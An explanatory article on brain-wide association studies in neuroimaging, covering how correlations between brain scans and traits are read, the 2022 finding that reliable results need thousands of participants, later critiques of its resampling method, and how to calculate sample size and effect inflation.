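# Brain-wide association studies and how many people they need

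## What a brain-wide association study is and how to read a correlation

A brain-wide association study (BWAS) relates ordinary differences between people in brain structure or function to differences in their cognition or psychiatric symptoms. Researchers scan many people, give each a test or questionnaire, and look for brain features that vary with the scores. The trait, ability or symptom score is called the phenotype, a term from genetics. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, formally defined the design, mainly to distinguish it from other brain imaging research, such as lesion studies, treatment studies and experiments that compare the same person under two conditions.

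Much of the interest in these studies comes from psychiatry. Marek and Laumann (2024) point out in *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* that two people with the same diagnosis can have quite different symptoms, and that different causes can lead to the same symptoms. A biomarker, a measurable sign of illness in the brain, might sort patients better than a list of symptoms does, and might eventually help clinicians predict who will fall ill. For that to work, the correlations have to be real and large enough to use. How well a study can establish this depends heavily on how many people it includes.

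### From a scan to a correlation

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces two kinds of picture. A structural scan shows anatomy in fine detail. Software uses it to trace the inner and outer surfaces of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the distance between them at a given point is the cortical thickness there. A functional scan (fMRI) is less detailed and repeats every second or so, recording changes in blood oxygenation, which follow neural activity only indirectly. Nobody knows exactly how blood oxygenation relates to neural activity, according to the editorial *Fostering reproducible fMRI research* (2017).

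Functional connectivity is the correlation over time between the fMRI signals of two brain regions. If the signals rise and fall together during the scan, connectivity is high. Researchers often measure it at rest, while the person lies in the scanner without a task to do.

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study is an American project with 11,874 participants aged nine and ten. A child in the study lies in a scanner for 20 minutes with open eyes while the machine records an image every 0.8 seconds, about 1,500 in all. Software discards the images in which the head moved too much, and Marek and colleagues kept only children with at least eight minutes of usable data. They divided the brain into 394 regions, 333 in the cortex and 61 below it, and correlated the signal of every region with that of every other. That makes 394 × 393 / 2 = 77,421 pairs, so each child has 77,421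 correlations. The child also takes the NIH Toolbox, a battery of cognitive tests, and gets a total score.

The researchers did this for 3,928 children. A scatter plot for a single pair of regions has one dot per child, with connectivity on the horizontal axis and test score on the vertical. The correlation across the dots is one brain-wide association. Doing this for every pair gives 77,421 associations with that one score, and correlating the score with cortical thickness at 59,412 points on the cortex adds one more for each point. This approach is called univariate because it tests one brain feature at a time. Multivariate methods combine many features into one prediction.

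The two correlations in this example are easy to confuse. Functional connectivity is the correlation between activity in two brain regions over time within one child. The association is a correlation across children, so a child with 1,500 images still counts as one data point.

### What a given r looks like

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1. To compute it, express each person's two measurements as distances from the average in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people spread around the average), multiply the two distances, and take the mean over everyone:

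r = (1/n) Σ zₓ z_y

Here n is the number of people, and zₓ and z_y are a person's standardized brain measure and score. If people above average on one measure are mostly above average on the other, most products are positive and so is r. Someone one standard deviation above average on the brain measure should score, on average, r standard deviations above average on the test. The square of r, r², is the share of the variance in scores that a straight-line prediction from the brain measure accounts for.

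The table below shows this for a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The last column assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

| r | r² | Expected score, one standard deviation above average on the brain measure | Standard deviation of scores around the prediction | Share of the upper half on the brain measure who are also in the upper half on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
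| 0.06 | 0.4% | 100.9 | 15.0 | 52% |
| 0.16 | 2.6% | 102.4 | 14.8 | 55% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 106.0 | 13.7 | 63% |
| 0.63 | 40% | 109.5 | 11.6 | 72% |

At r = 0.06, the scatterplot is a round cloud with no visible slope. At 0.16 it still looks round, and the trend is visible only with a fitted line. At 0.4 the cloud visibly tilts, though many people are still high on one measure and low on the other. The last row, 0.63, is the correlation between height and weight that Marek and Laumann report for the ABCD children.

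The first two values are typical of the strongest associations in this field, since only the top 1% of associations in the 2022 study exceeded 0.06 and the largest that held up in new participants was 0.16. Yarkoni (2009) notes in *Big Correlations in Little Studies* that systematic surveys of psychological and biomedical research rarely find correlations above 0.4. A correlation of 0.06 may still help a researcher understand how the brain works, but it is no use for judging an individual child.

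### Chance, thresholds and replication

Everything in the table describes a whole population, but researchers see only a sample. Sampling variability is the chance difference in a result between samples drawn from the same population. Even the strong correlation between height and weight varies widely in small samples. According to Marek and Laumann, a researcher who measures 25 of the ABCD children can find a correlation as weak as 0.25 or as strong as 0.95.

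A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the observed value. If a study were repeated many times with new samples, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95% or 99%, would contain the true value. For an observed correlation of 0.10 in 25 people, Marek and Laumann put the 99% interval at plus or minus 0.50, so the true value could be anywhere from a fairly strong negative correlation to a very strong positive one. The interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people.

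A significance threshold is a rule for deciding when to take a correlation seriously. Under the usual threshold, p < 0.05, a correlation passes if one at least as large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the true correlation is zero. People often misread this as the probability that the finding is false. The rule is tolerable for one test, but across 77,421 pairs of regions, about 3,900 would pass even if none were related to the phenotype.

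This is the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0000006. Marek and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.0000001. In *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026) revisited a study that had reported links between personality and resting connectivity, and extended its statistics to show how multiple comparisons affect such results.

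Stricter thresholds lower a study's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Power rises with the number of people and the size of the effect, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. A study with 20% power misses four out of five real effects, and the ones it detects tend to look larger than they are.

Replication means finding the same association again in new people. Marek and colleagues counted an association as replicated if it passed the same threshold in both samples with the same sign. Marek and Laumann distinguish this from generalizability, which is whether a result also holds in a population that differs in, say, age, location or income. A finding can replicate in similar people without generalizing to a different population.

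### Mapping what brains share

Brain imaging with a few dozen people can still be useful. Many of the field's well-known results concern what brains have in common, such as which regions respond more to words than to meaningless patterns. In such an experiment, each participant sees both and serves as their own comparison. Differences between participants obscure the shared pattern, and averaging removes much of their effect. Marek and colleagues found that an average over 25 people accurately represents how a group's brains are functionally organized.

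A BWAS studies those same differences between people, which averaging would remove. They are harder to detect than an average change within people when the number of participants is the same. Yarkoni compares a conventionally large within-person effect, an average change of 0.8 standard deviations, with a roughly equivalent correlation of 0.36 between people. With 20 participants and a threshold of p < 0.05, a study has a 92% chance of detecting the first and a 32% chance of detecting the second. At p < 0.001, a common threshold for searching the whole brain, the chances drop to about 40% and 2.6%.

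Marek and colleagues also showed that a sample of 25 people can be badly misleading. They drew 1,000 samples of that size from the ABCD data and correlated the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are active together at rest, with cognitive ability. One sample gave a significant positive correlation and another a significant negative one. They picked these two from the extremes of the 1,000 samples, so the pair shows that two laboratories can get opposite results by chance, not that they usually do.

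Some kinds of brain mapping may need more than 25 people. *Small sample sizes reduce the replicability of task-based fMRI studies* describes replicability at around 30 participants as relatively modest, even for experiments that measure the average response to a task. The average layout of brain networks seems easier to map than the response to a particular task.

### Early warnings about small samples

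Researchers who turned from mapping to individual differences mostly kept the sample sizes they were used to. Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, which discouraged larger samples. Szucs and Ioannidis (2020), in *Sample size evolution in neuroimaging research*, reviewed the most cited imaging papers from 1990 to 2012 and found a median of 12 participants in single-group fMRI experiments. In leading journals, the median was 23 in 2017 and 24 in 2018. These figures cover fMRI experiments in general, most of them mapping studies, so they do not by themselves show that the samples were too small for their purpose. But only 4 of 131 papers in 2017 and 5 of 142 in 2018 included a power calculation, made before the study, to check whether the sample was large enough.

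Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) gave the first prominent warning about correlations in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. They collected 274 significant correlations between brain activity and personal traits from 55 articles. In one study of 13 people, distress at social rejection correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Vul and colleagues argued that such correlations were too high to be believable, because measurement noise weakens any correlation. With plausible reliabilities of 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI, even a perfect underlying correlation would be measured on average as √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.74. Many of the published values were higher.

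To find out why, they wrote to the 55 teams that had published the articles, and 53 answered. In 28 studies, the researchers had searched the brain for voxels whose activity correlated with the trait across participants, then reported the correlation for those same voxels in the same data. Voxels are the small cubes of tissue that make up a scan. With tens or hundreds of thousands of them, some will correlate with the trait by chance, and selecting those guarantees a high reported correlation.

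Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations"*, called Vul and colleagues' argument overstated. They objected that the demand for retractions or restated results cast suspicion on sound statistical methods, though they agreed that researchers must account for multiple testing. Yarkoni agreed that the correlations were inflated but thought Vul and colleagues had misidentified the main cause. He argued that small samples and strict thresholds are enough to inflate correlations, even when nobody selects and measures on the same data. He cited a study of 14 people in which a personality trait related to extraversion correlated with anterior cingulate activity at between −0.63 and −0.84. A follow-up with 53 people found −0.28. He also knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more participants that had reported a correlation of 0.8, which is hard to explain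 if correlations of that size exist. Yarkoni's explanation seems more worrying to me because it also covers studies that followed every recommendation Vul and colleagues made.

Button and colleagues (2013), in *Power failure*, extended this criticism to neuroscience as a whole. They took the summary effects of published meta-analyses as the true effects and calculated each study's power, or its chance of detecting them. Median power was 21% across 730 studies. For brain imaging alone it was 8%, a figure that the review *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* repeats. If the meta-analyses overstated the effects, which is likely where journals prefer positive results, real power was even lower. However, Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalyzed the same 730 studies and found that they fall into several distinct groups,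 so a single median describes the field poorly. Power was particularly low in candidate-gene studies.

### The precedent in genetics

Candidate-gene studies had the same problem earlier and on a larger scale. In these studies, researchers pick a gene that looks biologically relevant to an illness and test whether its variants are more common among patients. The review *The Genetics of Major Depression* counted almost 200 genes tested for depression by 2013, in more than 1,500 articles, with few robust findings.

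Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, then tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence linking any of the genes to it. As a group, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes, and the researchers concluded that the many earlier positive results were probably false. This does not make depression any less heritable. Matthew Keller, the study's senior author, explained in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that very many variants influence it, each by a tiny amount.

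Genome-wide association studies suit that situation better. They test variants across the whole genome without guessing in advance which ones matter, apply a very strict threshold (p < 0.00000005) and use very large samples to make up for the lost power. With 322,580 people, *Genome-wide association study of depression phenotypes in UK Biobank* identified 17 locations in the genome, and their effects had the same direction in an independent sample. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) used data from 688,808 people with depression and more than 4.3 million without. Even so, a score that adds up the small effects of many variants explained at most 5.8% of the variance in liability to depression among Europeans, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24.

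Marek and colleagues present this recovery as an example for brain imaging. They expect BWAS to need fewer people than genetics did, because associations with brain features, though small, are larger than those with single genetic variants. Because the brain changes over time and responds to treatment, brain researchers can also follow the same person through a change instead of comparing different people, an option geneticists lack.

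## What the 2022 study of 50,000 people found

The 2022 study began with a failed replication. As Bhandari (2022) reports in *For accuracy, brain studies of complex behavior require thousands of people*, Marek's group had found a significant correlation between brain measures and cognitive ability in 1,000 children but could not find it in another 1,000. A sample of 1,000 was already about 40 times the usual size. The group therefore set out to measure how the results of a brain-wide association study change with the number of people in it.

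### Three datasets and thousands of simulated studies

Marek and colleagues used three of the largest collections of brain scans then available, which together covered almost 49,000 people. Besides the ABCD Study, these were the Human Connectome Project, which scanned a smaller group of young adults for much longer each, and UK Biobank, a British health database with brain scans of tens of thousands of older volunteers.

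| Dataset | Participants | Age | Scanners | Resting scan per person | People in the connectivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD Study | 11,874 | 9–10 | several types, 21 sites | 20 minutes | 3,928 |
| Human Connectome Project | 1,200 | 22–35 | one type, one site | 60 minutes | 900 |
| UK Biobank | 35,735 | 40–69 | one type | 6 minutes | 32,572 |

Most of the analysis used data from the ABCD children, and the two adult datasets served as a check. The group took 41 phenotypes from the ABCD data: cognitive tests, mental health scores, and a few demographic and physical measures such as age and body mass index. The two main examples are the total scores on the NIH Toolbox, which measures cognitive ability, and the Child Behavior Checklist, a questionnaire about emotional and behavioral problems that measures psychopathology (psychiatric symptoms in general).

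Head movement distorts measured connectivity, and children move a lot. The researchers therefore kept an image only if the head had shifted by less than 0.08 mm since the previous one. Together with the eight-minute minimum, this rule excluded about two-thirds of the enrolled children. The remaining children might have been unusual, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a looser rule that kept 9,753 children. The strongest 1% of associations were again about 0.06 or larger.

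To see what smaller studies would have found, the researchers treated the full sample as the whole population. A computer drew 25 children at random and calculated the correlation, and repeated this 1,000 times. It then did the same with samples of 33, 50, 70 and so on, in 16 steps up to the full sample. Each draw represents one laboratory running the study with that many participants, so the spread of the 1,000 results shows how much laboratories' results would differ by chance alone. The computer drew "with replacement", a detail that later turned out to matter. It put each child back before picking the next, so it could pick the same child twice.

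To test replication, the group used two halves of 1,964 children each. The halves matched on nine characteristics, including site, age, sex, parental education and family income. Siblings always went into the same half, because splitting them up would have made the halves more alike than independent samples.

### How strong the associations are

The median correlation across about 11 million associations between brain measures and phenotypes was 0.01, ignoring sign. A brain measure with that correlation accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variance in a score. The strongest 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06. The largest that replicated was 0.16, between functional connectivity and crystallized intelligence, the part of cognitive ability that rests on acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. These figures may be too high, because adjusting for family background and similar factors lowered the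 top 1% by an average of 0.014.

Earlier work had assumed much stronger correlations, ranging from 0.2 to 0.8 according to Marek and colleagues. Marek told Bhandari that a correlation of 0.8 between brain function and depression should have looked suspicious from the start, since even altitude and daily temperature correlate at only about 0.3.

With 25 people, the 99% confidence interval for a correlation was plus or minus 0.52, so small samples can easily produce correlations in the expected range by chance. Even with 1,964 children in each half of the sample, the largest 1% of associations were still inflated by an average of 0.07, or 78%.

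Marek and colleagues found similarly weak links with behavior when they used scans taken during tasks, which might exercise the ability in question more than rest does. When they added data from three tasks to the ABCD children's resting scans, the top 1% of correlations still started at about 0.06. In 844 adults from the Human Connectome Project, they correlated 39 behavioral measures with 86 task contrasts, which are differences in brain activity between two conditions of a task. These correlations had much the same distribution as those for resting connectivity.

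The strongest 10% of associations were spread across the sensory and motor cortex and the association cortex, which combines information from several senses and supports more complex thought. A study that examines only a few regions chosen in advance may therefore miss many associations, although it has fewer statistical tests to correct for.

### Comparing the datasets at equal size

The ABCD children came from 21 sites with several types of scanner, so differences between machines might have hidden stronger associations. The Human Connectome Project can be used to check this because it used one scanner and collected three times as much resting data per person. But comparing the two datasets directly would be misleading, because correlations vary more by chance in a sample of 900 than in one of 3,928. The smaller dataset would appear to have stronger associations even if the true ones were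 identical.

Marek and colleagues therefore drew 100 samples of 900 people from each of the ABCD Study and UK Biobank, to match the sample size of the Human Connectome Project. In all three datasets, they correlated connectivity with a measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The last row of the table, which is not from the study, gives the values that chance alone would produce in samples of 900 if no connection were related to intelligence. It uses the approximation that chance correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√n.

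| Samples of 900 people | Median correlation, ignoring sign | Top 1% exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Human Connectome Project | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| ABCD Study | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| UK Biobank | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Chance alone | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The agreement makes it unlikely that the ABCD results are weak merely because the participants were children or because the study used many scanners. The adults in the first row were scanned for an hour on a single machine, and their data did not show many correlations of 0.3. The researchers also compared one ABCD site, with 603 children, against the other 20 and found that results varied between samples to the same degree.

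They concluded that the distribution of effect sizes is universal to BWAS with current methods, but this comparison does not support so broad a claim. At 900 people, sampling noise accounts for most of the spread in every row, and that noise would be the same in any dataset. The UK Biobank values are indistinguishable from chance at this sample size. The comparison can rule out strong associations, but it cannot show that the weak ones are equally strong in all three datasets, let alone that they involve the same connections. The values are slightly higher in the Human Connectome Project, as expected if longer scans measure connectivity better.

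### Cognition and symptoms, function and structure

Cognitive tests had stronger associations with the brain than mental health questionnaires did, and functional connectivity had stronger associations with these measures than cortical thickness did. Marek and colleagues found both differences most clearly when they combined many brain features to predict a phenotype in new children. In *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) later reported that with 1,000 children to fit each model, 44% of the predictions from connectivity replicated, compared with 19% of those from cortical thickness.

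Repeated measurements of cortical thickness agree better than those of connectivity, and the symptom questionnaire is about as consistent as the cognitive tests, so poor measurement is not an obvious explanation. But a consistent questionnaire can still be a poor guide to anything in the brain. A total symptom score adds up many different problems, so two children can reach the same total with very different problems.

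The associations with symptoms were the weakest, which is unwelcome for psychiatry because its hope for a biomarker depends on them. Marek and colleagues suggested that future projects focus on brain function rather than structure, and on direct tests of behavior rather than questionnaires. This would improve the chance of finding associations that replicate, but researchers who want to understand depression can't replace measures of its symptoms with a vocabulary test.

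### How often studies of each size go wrong

Marek and colleagues also used the simulated studies to check how often smaller samples detected the associations that were significant in the full sample. Samples of 1,000 people missed between 75% and 100% of them. Of the associations that did reach significance, half were at least twice as large as in the full sample. Some also had the wrong sign, so a study would report that stronger connectivity goes with lower scores when the full sample shows the opposite.

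With a looser significance threshold, a study misses fewer real associations and exaggerates their strength less, but it reports more false positives and more associations with the wrong sign.

Associations rarely replicated. The researchers took those that were significant at p < 0.05 in one half of the children and looked for them in a sample of the same size from the other half. About 5% replicated with fewer than 500 people in each sample, rising to 25% with 1,964, the largest number the design allowed.

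An unrelated brain measure would also pass in the second sample 5% of the time by chance, or 2.5% of the time if the sign had to match. In samples below 500, a significant association from the first sample was therefore hardly more likely to pass again than one produced by noise.

Correcting for multiple comparisons removed false positives but reduced the share of findings that replicated. In a small sample, a strict threshold tends to select correlations that chance has exaggerated. Those correlations tend to be weaker in a new sample, so they often miss the same threshold.

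### The same analysis on random numbers

These error rates depend on treating a sample of 3,928 children as the whole population. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, tested that assumption by running the same procedure on simulated data with no associations. They gave each of 1,000 simulated people 1,225 random connectivity values and a random behavioral score, then resampled them as Marek and colleagues had done.

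The error curves looked much like the published ones. False negatives fell as the samples grew, and apparent statistical power at p < 0.05 rose to 63% at the full sample size. The correct figure was 5%, because there was nothing to detect. Burns and colleagues got 5% when they simulated new random participants each time instead of resampling the old ones. The apparent replication rate on noise also rose above 10%.

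The reason is that resampling adds a second layer of chance to the first. Suppose the true correlation is zero but the original 1,000 people happen to show 0.11, the largest of the 1,225 values in this simulation. New samples from the population would scatter around zero. Samples drawn from those same 1,000 people scatter around 0.11, so they keep "confirming" the accident. Across all 1,225 correlations the two variances add up:

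total variance = σ₁² + σ₂²

Here σ₁² is the sampling variance of the original sample and σ₂² is that of the resample. When the resample is as large as the original, the two are equal and the total is double what it should be (0.002 instead of 0.001 for 1,000 people). More correlations are then extreme, so more of them appear significant.

Burns and colleagues then added real effects to 500 of the 55,278 associations. The procedure overestimated power when the original sample was too small to detect the effects reliably and slightly underestimated it when the sample was ample. The bias mostly disappeared when resamples were no larger than a tenth of the original sample, so the ABCD error rates are trustworthy up to about 390 people. The figures for 1,000 people are less reliable and probably overestimate power, so the true rate of missed associations may be higher than reported.

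The largest correction is to the estimated power of the largest samples. Marek and colleagues reported 68% power for the full ABCD sample at their strictest threshold. The same analysis gave about 1% power for a sample of 4,000 in UK Biobank, where that is only about an eighth of the total. Burns and colleagues attribute the 68% mainly to resampling bias and conclude that replicating a typical univariate association takes tens of thousands of people, not thousands.

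Part of that gap probably arises because the two analyses test for different sets of associations. At the strictest threshold, a correlation has to reach about 0.085 to count as significant in 3,928 children but only about 0.03 in 32,572 adults. Most samples of 4,000 will miss a correlation of 0.03 under that threshold, whatever the resampling method. The number of people a study needs therefore depends on which associations it is meant to find. Burns and colleagues accept that the very largest associations replicate well with 4,000 people.

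### Memory for pictures

In *Neurofunctional underpinnings of individual differences in visual episodic memory performance*, a Swiss group (Geissmann, Coynel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the resampling exercise on a much more specific question. They scanned 1,498 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 in the same machine while the participants looked at 72 pictures. The participants then took a surprise test of episodic memory, which is memory for such experiences, by describing as many of the pictures as they could. They recalled between 5 and 55, with an average of 31.

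For each person, the researchers measured how much more strongly the brain responded to the pictures than to scrambled images. People who remembered more tended to have a stronger response in four regions: the left and right hippocampus, the posterior cingulate cortex, and the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. All four also appeared in the group's map of brain activity during successful memorizing, so good and bad memorizers could plausibly differ there. The test statistics at the strongest point of each region correspond to correlations of about 0.13 to 0.16, close to the largest that replicated in the 2022 study.

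Geissmann and colleagues then drew 5,000 random samples at each of 11 sizes, from 26 to 1,000 people. In small samples the correlations varied widely and often changed sign. They became stable in samples of more than about 500, and the researchers concluded that even in such a uniform group, a robust result requires between 500 and 1,000 people.

This number is more encouraging than "thousands", but it applies to effects that were already the strongest in the brain. The researchers chose the four regions because they were significant in all 1,498 participants, then drew every sample from those same participants. The sample estimates were therefore bound to converge on the full-sample value, even if that value was inflated. "Settled" is also a loose standard. If the true correlation is 0.15, a study of 500 people still has a 95% interval from roughly 0.06 to 0.23, which is narrow enough to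 show that the association exists but too wide to measure it well. Researchers who don't know in advance which regions matter, or who study a phenotype with weaker associations, will need more people.

### Small effects or none at all

The call for samples in the thousands brought press coverage, editorials and, according to The Transmitter's *Breaking down the winner's curse*, a backlash. In one of the more radical replies, Winkler, Pine and Linke accepted the numbers but disputed what they meant. They wrote on the neuroimaging blog Brainder that larger samples help only if there are associations to find, and that the evidence seemed to suggest there were none.

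The distributions from the three datasets overlap and all peak at almost zero, but Winkler and colleagues argued that this does not mean the same connections matter in each dataset. A given connection could correlate with intelligence at 0.1 in one dataset and −0.1 in another, and the distributions could still look identical. They also pointed to a supplementary figure in which average connectivity agrees almost perfectly across the datasets, while the relation between connectivity and complex phenotypes does not.

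They offered two reasons why associations might be missing. Earlier work by the same researchers suggested that similar symptoms can come from quite different changes in brain connectivity, and if so, averaging over patients finds nothing. Or the traits psychologists measure may not correspond to anything an MRI scanner can detect. In that case, adding people only makes trivial effects statistically significant, and the money would be better spent on new ways of imaging the brain and on more reliable phenotypes.

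Much of the 2022 evidence is compatible with chance. The median correlation in 3,928 children was 0.01, and chance alone would give about 0.011. The results from the matched samples of 900 were also close to chance. The error curves can't distinguish real associations from chance, because Burns and colleagues have produced similar curves from random numbers.

The strongest associations are harder to dismiss as noise. In 3,928 children, noise alone would put the cutoff for the top 1% of correlations at about 0.04, but the observed cutoff was above 0.06. This suggests that some of the associations are real but doesn't prove it, because neighboring brain measures are correlated and a single chance fluctuation can affect thousands of them at once. The 41 phenotypes also included age and body mass index, which might account for some of the larger values.

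Results in new children are better evidence because a chance finding in one half of the sample is unlikely to recur in the other. The 25% replication rate at 1,964 people is well above the 5% expected from noise, and also above the rate of just over 10% that Burns and colleagues got by resampling noise. A correlation of 0.16 in 1,964 children is about seven standard errors from zero, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance even in 11 million attempts. A model that combined many connections, fitted on one half of the children, predicted crystallized intelligence in the other half with a correlation of 0.39. This means that roughly the same pattern of connections was informative in both halves, the kind of overlap that Winkler and colleagues found missing.

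For cognitive ability, then, the strong form of the objection is wrong. Associations exist, although they may partly reflect family circumstances rather than how brains produce intelligence. Both halves also came from the same study, with the same scanners and procedures, and Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly sampling one dataset overstates how well results will reproduce in a different one. Whether the same connections predict intelligence in both American children and British adults is a separate question.

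The objection is stronger for other phenotypes. Predictions of psychopathology in new children were weaker than those of cognitive ability, and those of personality look weaker still. *From big associations to big practices* describes a study of 1,107 people that found no significant relationship between brain structure and the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. A systematic review and meta-analysis likewise found no structural differences that replicate. A sample of 1,107 would probably be enough to detect a correlation of 0.1 in a single test, but it could easily miss one of 0.03, particularly after correction for many tests. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 with 80% power would take about 78,500 people for a single test at p < 0.05, which is more than all three datasets contain together.

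## Calculating how many people a study needs and how small studies inflate effects

The figure of 78,500 people for a correlation of 0.01 comes from a standard formula:

n = ((z_threshold + z_power) / atanh r)² + 3

Here r is the true correlation that the study is meant to detect.

The two z values are distances in standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance between a sample's estimate and the true value. The first value, z_threshold, is how far from zero an estimate must be to count as significant. Allowing for both positive and negative correlations, it is 1.96 for p < 0.05 and 5.33 for p < 10⁻⁷. If the true correlation were exactly at that distance, half of all samples would fall short of it and power would be 50%. The second value, z_power, is the extra distance needed for higher power. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

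The term atanh r is Fisher's z transformation of r, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). Because a correlation can't exceed 1, estimates of a strong correlation bunch up below that limit and scatter unevenly. The transformation stretches the scale near the limit, so the estimates approximately follow a bell curve. According to *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, the variance of that curve is 1/(n − 3), so the standard error is 1/√(n − 3). A study has the intended power when atanh r is z_threshold + z_power standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives the formula, including the 3 at the end.

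For r = 0.06, atanh r is 0.06007. At p < 0.05 and 80% power, the z values add up to 2.802. Dividing by 0.06007 gives 46.64, squaring gives 2,175, and adding 3 gives about 2,180 people. At p < 10⁻⁷ and the same power, the z values add up to 6.168, and the study needs about 10,500 people.

The table gives the results for other correlations, with numbers above 1,000 rounded to the nearest ten.

| True r | p < 0.05, 80% power | p < 0.05, 90% power | p < 10⁻⁷, 80% power |
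|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2,180 | 2,910 | 10,550 |
| 0.10 | 783 | 1,050 | 3,780 |
| 0.16 | 305 | 407 | 1,460 |
| 0.20 | 194 | 259 | 929 |
| 0.40 | 47 | 62 | 215 |

For weak correlations, the first column is close to 7.85/r², so halving the correlation quadruples the number of people needed. Published calculations agree with the column. StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation*, a help page for statistical software, also gives 47 for r = 0.4, and *Localizing sensory processing sensitivity and its subdomains within its relevant trait space* gives 783 for r = 0.1. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, cite a slightly different calculation that gives 801 people for an association explaining 1% of the variance (r = 0.1).

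Personality researchers may need to plan for smaller correlations. *From big associations to big practices* plots the required sample size for correlations of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, for which the formula gives about 3,140, 8,720 and 19,620 people.

### Why the 2022 study gives 9,500

Marek and colleagues reported that detecting a correlation of r = 0.06 with 80% power requires 2,200 people at p < 0.05 and 9,500 at p < 10⁻⁷. The first number matches the formula's 2,180 after rounding, but the second is about 1,000 too low by the same formula.

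This is probably because they calculated it with the exact Bonferroni threshold, 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, rather than the stricter 10⁻⁷ they report. The formula then gives about 9,400, and rounding could explain the rest. Counting correlations in only one direction would not explain the gap, since it lowers the requirement only to about 10,100. A study that uses 10⁻⁷ therefore needs the higher number that the formula gives for that threshold.

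Both numbers come from the formula, so the resampling bias that Burns and colleagues found does not affect them. They do depend on the assumption that the true correlation is 0.06.

Correcting for 77,421 tests raises the number of people needed only about fourfold. A researcher who names ten connections in advance and corrects for ten tests needs about 3,690 people, as long as one of the ten has a true correlation of 0.06.

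### A study with 25 people

Suppose a laboratory scans 25 people and tests one connection whose true correlation with the phenotype is 0.06. The standard error is 1/√22, or 0.213, so the true correlation is only 0.28 standard errors from zero. A result has to be almost two standard errors from zero to be significant.

With 25 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.40 to be significant at p < 0.05. Any significant result the laboratory gets is therefore at least six times the true value.

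If 1,000 laboratories ran this study, about 59 would get a significant result. Power is therefore about 6%, barely above the 5% expected from chance alone. About 47 of the 59 significant correlations would be positive and 12 negative, so a fifth would have the wrong sign. Their average size, ignoring sign, would be about 0.46.

The next table shows how this changes as the sample grows. The true correlation is always 0.06 and the threshold is p < 0.05.

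| People | Smallest significant r | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average significant r, ignoring sign | Chance that two such studies are both significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 6% | 21% | 0.46 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 9% | 6% | 0.24 | 0.8% |
| 500 | 0.088 | 27% | 0.2% | 0.11 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 47% | under 0.1% | 0.086 | 23% |
| 2,180 | 0.042 | 80% | under 0.1% | 0.067 | 64% |

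As studies get larger, wrong signs become rare well before inflated correlations do. If the true correlation is 0.06, a significant result from a study of 500 people will almost always have the right sign, but will still be nearly twice the true correlation on average. The error rates observed in the 2022 study were often worse because most brain-wide associations are weaker than 0.06.

The same arithmetic applies to the personality study of 14 people that Yarkoni criticized. With 14 people, no correlation weaker than about 0.53 is significant. If the −0.28 from the larger follow-up was correct, any significant result in the first study had to be at least almost twice as strong as the true correlation.

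### Magnitude and sign errors

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend calculating two quantities for individual studies. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, which measures Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant estimates, ignoring sign, divided by the size of the true effect. In the 25-person example, the Type S error rate is 21% and the exaggeration ratio is about 7.7.

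The calculation estimates what would happen if the study were repeated many times with the same design. It requires an assumed true effect, the standard error and the significance threshold. The assumed effect has to come from outside the study, because a small study's own significant estimate is inflated and would make the design look adequate. At 80% power, significant estimates exaggerate the true effect by a factor of only 1.12 on average, and about one in a million has the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem below 50% power and sign errors become a problem below 10%.

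One of their examples was a study of 2,972 people, which reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for other parents. Earlier research on births had mostly found differences of no more than about one percentage point. If the true difference was one point, a significant result from this study had a 19% chance of having the wrong sign and was on average eight times too large. If the true difference was 0.3 points, the chance of a wrong sign rises to about 40% and the average exaggeration to about 25 times. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take at least a million people. Almost 3,000 people is a large sample by the standards of psychology, but it was far too small for this question. Thousands of people could likewise be too few to detect a weak brain association.

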